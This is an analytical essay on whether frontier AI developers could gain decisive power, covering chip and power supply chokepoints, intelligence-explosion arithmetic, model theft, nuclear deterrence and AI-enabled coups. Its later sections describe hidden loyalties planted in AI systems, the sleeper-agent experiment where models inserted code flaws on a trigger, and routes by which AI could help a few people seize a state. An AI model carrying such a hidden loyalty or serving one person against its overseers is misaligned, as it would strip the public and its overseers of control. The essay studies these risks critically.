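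Customers have to provide the rest of Anthropic's money. They paid $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Many customers pay by usage and could leave at any time, while Anthropic owes its suppliers minimum payments for years.

Roosevelt could keep the bomb project going by deciding to. Anthropic's founders can outvote every shareholder, but they can't vote themselves customers.

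### Chips, machines and electricity

Frontier developers rent or own data centres full of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company with around 40,000 employees, designs most of these chips but doesn't make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC needs machines that print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML employs over 40,000 people and depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors in these machines.

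These three suppliers together have more than 160,000 employees, compared with the 125,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Many of them make products unrelated to AI, such as phone chips, whereas the workers at Oak Ridge were helping to build the bomb. But no AI company could do without the suppliers' workers or quickly train replacements.

A company can reduce its dependence on Nvidia more easily than on TSMC. Anthropic uses chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, so it could keep operating if Nvidia refused to sell to it. But TSMC makes the leading chips for all three designers.

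*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), argues that AI "lacks the chokepoints" that help governments to control nuclear weapons, because companies large and small can get data and computing power. That is a fair description of ordinary AI. Anyone can download a capable open model, and DeepSeek showed how far clever methods can stretch a limited supply of chips. But it is wrong about frontier AI, which needs chips that one company makes with machines from another, ASML. Governments were already using these chokepoints when the paper was published. The Netherlands had kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022.

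ASML's position rests mostly on know-how, so it may be harder to break than Groves's uranium monopoly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

Electricity is easier to obtain than advanced chips but slow to connect. The largest new AI data centres need a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and might use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. New power lines can take years to build and gas turbines years to be delivered, so some developers have built their own power plants.

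### How quickly could a supplier stop a developer?

The times below are rough judgements based on how each business works, since no supplier has ever cut off a leading American developer completely.

| Supplier | What it could do | When the developer would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Switch off access | Within minutes, though contracts usually require notice |
| Electricity company | Cut off a site | At once, but only at that site |
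| Nvidia | Stop selling chips | Within months, as growth slowed; existing chips would keep running |
| TSMC | Stop making chips | After three to five months, once chips already in production ran out |
| ASML | Stop selling or servicing machines | After a year or more, unless it disabled machines already in use |
| Investors | Refuse more money | When cash ran short, possibly years later |
| Government | Forbid sales, exports or operation | Within days, if it had the legal power |

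Data-centre owners pose the most immediate threat to frontier AI companies, and some also compete with them. Fried reports that Anthropic may pay Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which develops rival AI models, up to $3.1 billion a month for computing. That is about twice what Anthropic spent per month on all compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, which leaves very little time to replace so much computing, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build. Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sales as well as computing, since nearly half of its revenue in early 2026 came through their online marketplaces.

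ASML could also exert its influence faster than one might expect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Disabling them would affect every leading developer at about the same time, as would a blockade of the island.

A government can block a supplier's sales without owning the supplier. In April 2025 American officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement took effect immediately, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. The government changed its mind about three months later.

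A supplier that cut off a developer would usually hurt itself too. Nvidia and TSMC own shares in Anthropic, and both earn a great deal from AI, so a sudden refusal is unlikely unless the supplier is a competitor, has a better customer or is obeying a government. A supplier such as TSMC could stop a developer's work by withholding chips, but it has no say in what a model learns or who may use it. Similarly, DuPont built the Manhattan Project's reactors at Hanford but did not choose the bombs' targets.

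### AI in place of experts

AI may be starting to reduce the number of experts that a difficult project needs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

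One specialist with a strong enough model can now originate a proof that generations of the world's best mathematicians had failed to find. The proof here also depended on the thousands of people who had built Claude and the chips it ran on, but once a model exists, the next discovery doesn't need all those people again.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because it requires no materials and a computer can check a proof without an experiment. But bomb designers have to learn from tests, as those at Livermore did.

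For a project that needs factories, the saving depends on how much of the cost was expert work in the first place. If experts account for a share *s* of the cost and AI makes their work *k* times cheaper, the project costs

1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*

of what it did before. Scientific work was about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Making it ten times cheaper would have left the total at 0.92 + 0.008, or about 93 per cent. The construction workers at Hanford would still have had to pour the concrete.

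This sum leaves out the possibility that AI would have found a better method. A model that had made centrifuges work in 1942 might have avoided much of the cost of Oak Ridge, which was several times the scientists' budget. That might have made the project small enough for a poorer country. So AI could reduce the number of builders indirectly, by finding designs that need fewer. The Riemann proof makes this more plausible for problems that are mostly theoretical, but it isn't evidence that AI can run a factory. An army also needs people who will follow orders or machines that can fight in their place.

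Anthropic's own programming is better evidence about a working organisation. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), from the news site Infobae, reports that the October filing also puts each engineer's daily code contribution in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

Forty-five times as much code is probably not worth 45 times as much, because code is useful only if it does something somebody needs. Anthropic used Claude but still increased its staff more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, although that reflects demand for the product as well as the staff's productivity. So far AI has let the company do much more with each expert, and has also given it reasons to hire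 more.

AI could make these companies less dependent on their employees, which would change who has power inside them. OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back in 2023 because nobody could replace them. If a model could do most of their work, a walkout would do much less damage, and the few people with the deciding votes would have less reason to listen to the rest. Those few would then depend even more on their suppliers, because a company that had replaced its engineers with AI would lose them all whenever its data centres shut down.

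## Could a lead in AI become decisive?

Some AI researchers think a leading developer could become a threat to a state, even if it depends on suppliers for every chip, because AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design one cleverer still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". If one developer went through it before the others, a lead of a few months might grow too large for any rival to close.

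### From a basement project to a leading company

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this for weeks on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a small project could outrun the rest of the world. He compared AI development to building Fermi's first reactor, where the chain reaction kept dying out as workers added layers of uranium and graphite, until one more layer let it sustain itself and grow. An AI just good enough to improve itself might cross a similar threshold, and only its builders would have such an AI.

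Hanson replied that innovations usually arrive in many small pieces from many organisations, which copy, buy and sell them. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single group kept the gains to itself. If AI caused a similar jump in growth, he expected most of the world to speed up together.

So far Hanson has been closer on who makes the progress, since several companies have advanced side by side while borrowing one another's methods. But one general approach has done much of what he expected to require many specialised parts, so Yudkowsky was closer on the kind of progress. Today's frontier models do, however, cost more than a basement project could afford.

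In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the feared outcome a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning superiority great enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. He thought that gaining one depended mainly on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, a project a few months ahead would finish that transition before anyone else had started it, but if the transition took decades, rivals would have time to catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea through later writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

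*Could a company overpower nations?*, by the AI forecaster Cotra (2026), applies the argument to companies. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, Cotra expects governments to need AI to defend themselves against AI. If one company's models became vastly better than all others, no other models would be good enough for that defense, and people might have to rely on Claude, for example, "to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

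The argument has five premises:

1. One developer is ahead when AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Feedback widens the gap between that developer and its rivals.
3. Rivals cannot copy or steal the result.
4. Superior AI quickly yields military or economic power.
5. Existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons, fail.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Someone will probably be ahead when AI can do AI research, but perhaps not by much. Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are only months behind the best public models.

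Predictions of a runaway leader have not done well so far. Amadori and colleagues quote a 2023 Anthropic pitch to investors, which forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". At the end of 2026, no company is that far ahead.

Public models are an imperfect guide to which company is ahead, however, because the leading companies have stronger, unreleased ones. A company could be further ahead than its products suggest, or could have lost its lead without its customers noticing. Cotra replies to the objection that the companies are close by arguing that a small gap would be enough if progress became very fast.

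### How much AI research can AI do?

AI already does a substantial share of AI research, but the evidence suggests that it still needs people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how much of this research AI performs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's first estimate, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. That estimate is for August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind both numbers, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

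AI can do a large share of research work without speeding it up by the same proportion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it had doubled the speed.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the harder programming tasks, which involved the code that runs finished models.

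Research also consists of long chains of such tasks. If a project needed five in a row and each had a 46 per cent chance of success, an agent would complete all five without help about 2 per cent of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). That estimate is too pessimistic if the agent can notice a failure and try again, but it shows why people are still needed even when AI can do nearly half of the tasks.

Inventing a new method seems even harder for AI models. When Epoch AI tested two models in October 2026, one recovered only 15 per cent of the gain from a method that people had devised, and the other only 2 per cent.

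Models do much better when they can immediately get a score showing whether an idea has worked. In an Anthropic experiment earlier in the year, a team of Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost by using the weak teacher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week.

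The same article describes a test of judgement in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It chose at least as well as the researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The article also cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that the length of task the models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate they would go from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month in about a year and a half. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, but a forecast based only on what agents failed to do in October could soon be out of date.

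### Does feedback widen the gap?

Suppose the leader starts using AI that makes research ten times faster, and its nearest rival gets equally good AI three months later. In those three months the leader makes

3 months × 10 = 30 months

of progress at the old pace. When the rival reaches the starting line, the leader is two and a half years of ordinary progress beyond it. If both companies then work at the faster pace, the gap stays at 30 months of old-pace progress, though the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's present position. So the lead has not become any longer in time, but each month of it is worth ten times as much.

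Tenfold is a common assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it likely that advanced AI would drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But AI researchers cannot work ten times faster if they have to wait for experiments, which need compute. If a share *c* of research time goes on things AI cannot shorten, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

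1 ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *k*).

With *k* at 10, the result depends heavily on *c*.

| Share of research time AI cannot shorten | Overall speed-up | What a three-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 30 months of old-pace progress |
| 20 per cent | 3.6 times | 11 months |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 5.5 months |

Anthropic's own estimate of less than a doubling would put the result for a three-month lead below six months. In the last row, even infinitely fast AI researchers could not raise that result above six months, because half of the time would still be spent waiting.

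The best reply is that *c* can fall. AI might choose better experiments, learn more from small ones or make each one run faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full AI self-improvement, in which only compute limits the pace. Compute might still be a tight limit, because AI systems doing research run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments or customers.

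Diminishing returns could also prevent the gap from widening. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics. Let *A* be the AI's efficiency, meaning how much useful research it gets out of each chip. With compute *C*, the total amount of AI labour is *C* × *A*. In a common economic model, *A* then improves at a rate proportional to

(*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

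Here λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work, and β is higher when ideas become harder to find more quickly. If compute stays fixed, the rate is proportional to *A*^r, where *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when *r* is 1, faster than exponential when *r* is above 1, and slower than exponential when *r* is below 1.

To see how this affects a race, suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, one year behind. The table gives the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the rival's.

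| Growth | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (*r* = ½) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Exponential, doubling yearly (*r* = 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Faster than exponential (*r* = 2) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11 |

The leader's proportional advantage grows only in the bottom row. Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that once AI automates its own research, progress will compound exponentially and any gap can only grow. In this model, exponential growth leaves the ratio between the two developers unchanged. The ratio widens only if λ is larger than β, meaning that extra AI labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Nobody knows either value well enough to say whether λ exceeds β.

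The bottom row also cannot continue for long, because the formula makes efficiency infinite in year ten. Ord argues that real growth would stop following such a curve earlier than these models suggest, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. He calls the length of a cycle the generation time, a term also used for nuclear chain reactions. Efficiency could approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrank towards zero, but training a model or making a chip will always take some time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks AI that improves AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

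Generation time also affects how much a given lead matters. A rival three months behind is one generation behind if each new generation of AI takes three months, but 13 generations behind if each takes a week. An intelligence explosion that only required rewriting software would be far faster than one that depended on building new chip factories.

### Could rivals copy or steal the result?

Model weights are far easier to copy than an atomic bomb was. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that frontier companies are far from ready to keep out sophisticated state attackers. He cites experts at RAND who thought adequate defences were years away. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their compute for running and adapting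 the models.

A rival can also learn from a strong model without breaking in, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This method is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but it costs much less to develop.

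The leader could stop distillation by not selling its best model, but it would then lose revenue it needs to pay its suppliers. Withholding the model also would not stop an employee or a state from stealing it.

A better reply to the threat of theft is that stolen models would quickly become obsolete. Even the fastest leaks about the atomic bomb took about two months. If AI research ran ten times faster, a thief who got each model two months late would be behind by as much progress as used to take 20 months. The thief would also need chips. With a quarter of the leader's compute, it could run only a quarter as many copies of the same AI researcher.

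Theft would therefore be most useful to a state that already had a lot of compute. It might keep China close to the United States while doing very little for a small country. Theft would also help a rival keep up more in a slow intelligence explosion than in a fast one, although even in a fast one, a rival that stole the right model early could start its own intelligence explosion.

### From better AI to power

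Better AI may take a long time to produce military power. In the same Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for a swarm of drones. Somebody would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details and get an armed force to adopt the drones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would be uneven. They expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can find answers by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Since weapons need testing, a tenfold gain in AI research might lead to a much smaller gain in weapons.

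But a modest acceleration could still upset military plans, which assume that technology changes slowly. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in submarine detection tenfold from 2030. In their scenario, the field would make as much progress by 2040 as it would have made in a century at the old rate, before the last of 12 planned American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. A navy would still have to build the new sensors and place them across the oceans, but its enemies could not replace their submarines quickly either.

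Hacking requires no factories, so it is the most likely way for an AI developer to gain power quickly. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

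For a short time, Anthropic, a private company, had a hacking capability that many governments would have wanted, and it decided who else could use it. Some of the world's largest software companies needed its permission to use the best tool for checking their own products, which was a small version of the dependence Cotra describes.

Anthropic's lead with Mythos lasted about three weeks, going by public dates. By the end of April, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on its hacking tests and could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February, so its real head start may have been closer to two months, though OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 before releasing it.

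In two months, a state could steal a great many secrets but probably could not conquer another country. Like the Enigma decrypts, the advantage was valuable but easy to lose, because each flaw is useful only until the software's owner fixes it. Anthropic also gave its advantage to defenders, so the case shows what a company could do first but not what an aggressive one could have gained.

### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

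A state or company with superior AI would need to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons to dominate them all. Fearon thinks it could do this only by destroying all of an enemy's weapons before launch or by building a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers both unlikely, even for AI far cleverer than people.

In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random. Hackers might disable an enemy's communications, but only for a while, and a worried state could disconnect more of its nuclear systems from outside networks.

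A defence has to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its enemy can stop each one with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about one in twenty.

At 99.9 per cent it rises to 74 per cent, which still leaves about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. Fearon adds that a state facing perfect missile defence could deliver bombs in other ways, such as by underwater drone. It could also smuggle them into the enemy's country in advance, since governments have never managed to keep out illegal drugs.

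His main example is North Korea, whose small arsenal deters an American invasion. The United States is far richer but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons programme. By the same logic, AI that made the American economy several times larger would not help much.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, claims that the military advantage of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He imagines much better sensors, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also criticise Fearon for asking how anyone could usefully define an intelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, since a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely.

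Fearon's argument is stronger for any lead of a few years. An attacker needs nearly everything to work the first time, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. Robot factories would also take time to build and be hard to hide. The argument weakens as the assumed technology gap grows, since nobody can say what a century of military research would produce. It also assumes that states will respond in time. Fearon accepts that even a partial improvement in first-strike ability could set off a dangerous arms race or tempt a frightened leader to strike first.

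Fearon's argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally. He allows that AI could help an attacker take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or take land that a nuclear state does not regard as vital. An AI lead could therefore greatly shift the balance of power while falling well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

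Rivals might also act before the leader finished. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that no great power would let another reach superintelligence undisturbed. According to the center's AI Safety Newsletter, they reasoned that a state that built superintelligence could threaten its rivals if it controlled the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, by cyberattacks or, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Since every state would know this, the threat alone might deter a bid for dominance. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

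The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. The victim of a nuclear attack knows what has happened and has an obvious reason to retaliate, whereas here a state would have to attack first, based on what it thought a rival was about to do. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of such an attack is not credible. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all of the other's without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

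Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that the right measures could make its response less dangerous. Their view of the motive is convincing, but a superpower would also have to judge when a response was needed. An outsider could easily be as wrong about whether a company's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly as Compton was about the German bomb, since the most important evidence would be inside the company.

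A cyberattack that delayed the leading project by three months would cancel a three-month lead, even if it didn't destroy the project. The attack would have to come at the right time, though. In a slow intelligence explosion, rivals would have time to watch the leader's progress, debate a response and attack, but they could also use that time to catch up without attacking. Their reason to attack would be strongest in a fast explosion, when they would have the least time to realize they needed to.

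Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looked like harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would rise if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points to a problem from Fearon's work on the causes of war. Two states could usually both do better by making a deal than by fighting. But a state about to become overwhelmingly strong cannot easily make a believable promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

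Fear of a decisive strategic advantage could lead to war even if no state can gain one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that such an advantage is possible, but warn that other governments might attack if they believed the United States was about to gain it. They suggest that the United States find ways to show that it would not use AI to threaten another state's survival, but admit that this would be hard to make credible. A state that nobody could punish would face few consequences for breaking a public promise, and a future president might not feel bound by it. A rival that doubted such an advantage was possible would need less reassurance. Governments get much of their information about AI from its developers, so developers influence those doubts. If they say that a lead of a few months will be decisive, they could make war more likely even if they are wrong.

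## Could a few insiders use AI to seize a state?

A few insiders who seized a powerful state's government could gain its AI, army and wealth without defeating it in a war. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people rely on advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. There is no known case of one. The argument that one could happen starts from the fact that ordinary coups are difficult because the plotters need a lot of help.

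### Why coups need many people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh concluded in *Seizing Power* that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. He drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. An officer who joins the losing side may face a firing squad, so most officers try to work out who will win. Scholars used to compare coups either to battles, which the more skilful side wins, or to elections, in which officers back the side they prefer. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to a review by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

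A coup can therefore succeed because people expect it to. Plotters seize radio and television stations to announce that they have already won. Senior generals do better than junior officers, partly because their claims are easier to believe. Coups also tend to involve little bloodshed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers are reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

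In August 1991 the Soviet officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than their opponents. But Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread the impression that soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain their troops would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament and soon gave up.

Orbach doubts that beliefs matter as little as Singh suggests, and points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the revolt, and hardly anyone would defy a ruler they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station, but President Recep Erdogan spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone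 and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases count against Singh's account of how people choose sides, but they still support his main point, because each coup failed when too few people would go along with it.

The idea that specialists could seize a state without such support is much older than AI. Guillaud (2026), in *Programmer la prise de pouvoir*, quotes the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, who described insurrection as a machine that only technicians could start or stop. Malaparte admired the small squads that seized Petrograd's telephone exchange and power stations for the Bolsheviks in 1917. But most of the city's garrison supported the Bolsheviks or stayed out of the way, so the squads did not take power alone.

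A plot that needs helpers is also hard to hide. Suppose everyone who knows about it has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that ten plotters all keep the secret is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. With a hundred plotters, it falls to about 13 per cent.

Rulers also need people after a coup, to run ministries, pay taxes and keep factories open. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have served human interests only because they needed human participation to function. If AI did the work and generated the government's revenue, a general strike would be a much weaker threat.

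### How AI could replace accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking, and identify three things that would make a coup easier.

One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an order, but designers could build AI systems that always obey one person. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law but never decide which comes first.

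Such a workforce would also solve an old problem for dictators. A talented general is useful but could lead a coup, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) writes that AI could help dictators by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

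Another danger is a hidden loyalty, which would make an AI system behave normally until the person it secretly served gave an order. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would help design their successors and could pass the loyalty on. An army might test its weapons carefully and still miss it, because someone had introduced it several generations earlier.

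Some experimental evidence makes hidden loyalties plausible. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a loyalty useful in a coup would have to do much more than this, guiding a model through long plans in unfamiliar situations and surviving being passed from one generation of models to the next.

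The last danger is that only a few people might have access to the most capable AI. Companies have good reasons to restrict dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and security rules could further limit access to some executives or officials. These precautions against hackers and terrorists could leave a handful of people with better strategic advice and hacking tools than anyone else in the country.

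Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. In three of them, the armed forces already use autonomous weapons widely, and the plotters take control through a badly designed chain of command, a hidden loyalty in the AI, or hacking. In the fourth, they secretly build a force of their own. A leader could also gradually weaken the courts and the opposition without force, by using AI for propaganda, surveillance and finding legal loopholes.

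The slow route might never include an event anyone would recognise as a coup. In one such future that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

### Billions of workers by 2030?

Forethought estimates that an AI company could run "millions or billions" of human-equivalent copies by 2030. The text for one of its diagrams gives 1 to 10 billion copies. Each would work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times the 1,800 or so that an American worker does. Together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, but a footnote to the same report puts the low end of that range at 5 million.

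The gap comes from an assumption about efficiency. The report supposes that AI will get as much useful work from each computing operation as the human brain does. The number of copies is then

copies = total operations per second ÷ operations per second for one brain.

Estimates of the second figure run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, a factor of 10,000. Both ends of the footnote's range imply that the company can perform about 10²³ operations per second in total.

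| Operations per second for one copy | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

So the figure of 1 to 10 billion copies holds only if doing a brain's work takes no more than 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is near the bottom of the range. With the middle value, there would be only a tenth to a hundredth as many copies.

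The assumed total compute is also optimistic. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one company would need the equivalent of 100 million of them. That many chips would use more than 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of average American electricity consumption. Newer chips need several times less power for the same work, but this would still be an enormous amount of compute for one company to have by 2030. The company would also need much of its compute to serve customers, who would notice if they lost access to it.

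The argument doesn't depend on having billions of AI workers, though. Even 5 million would be nearly a thousand times Anthropic's present staff and a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million full-time researchers. With just 50,000, a plotter would still have more analysts than most governments. The more serious problem is the lack of physical force, because AI advisers in a data centre can't occupy a parliament, however many or brilliant they are.

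### Company heads, heads of state and generals

The people who might attempt a coup start with different advantages, so each would need AI to have taken over different jobs.

| Who | What they already have | What they lack | What AI would have to replace first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | The best models, before anyone else | Soldiers and legal authority | The company's own researchers and security staff, then many of the army's soldiers |
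| Head of state | Legal authority and formal command of the army | Soldiers and officials willing to break the law | Much of the army, police or civil service |
| Senior military officer | Troops and knowledge of the command system | Support from other units | Enough soldiers to defeat or frighten off the rest |

Among insiders, a company head is the furthest from being able to seize a state. A few founders and directors may hold the deciding votes in an AI company, but those votes don't give them an army, and the government can act against them first. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled access to its newest models on the Trump administration's orders, Aldane reports in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. If the company tried to build its own armed force, it would need factories, which are harder to hide than software.

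A head of state can do most of the preparation legally, by ordering ministries and the army to adopt AI. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that human limitations restrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. A president has too little time to supervise millions of officials, but AI systems could check every decision against the president's wishes.

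A general already has weapons, and Singh's evidence suggests that coups led from the top of the army are the most likely to succeed. With automated units, a general would not need to persuade junior officers. But other generals would have automated units too, unless the army had put most of these units under one person's command.

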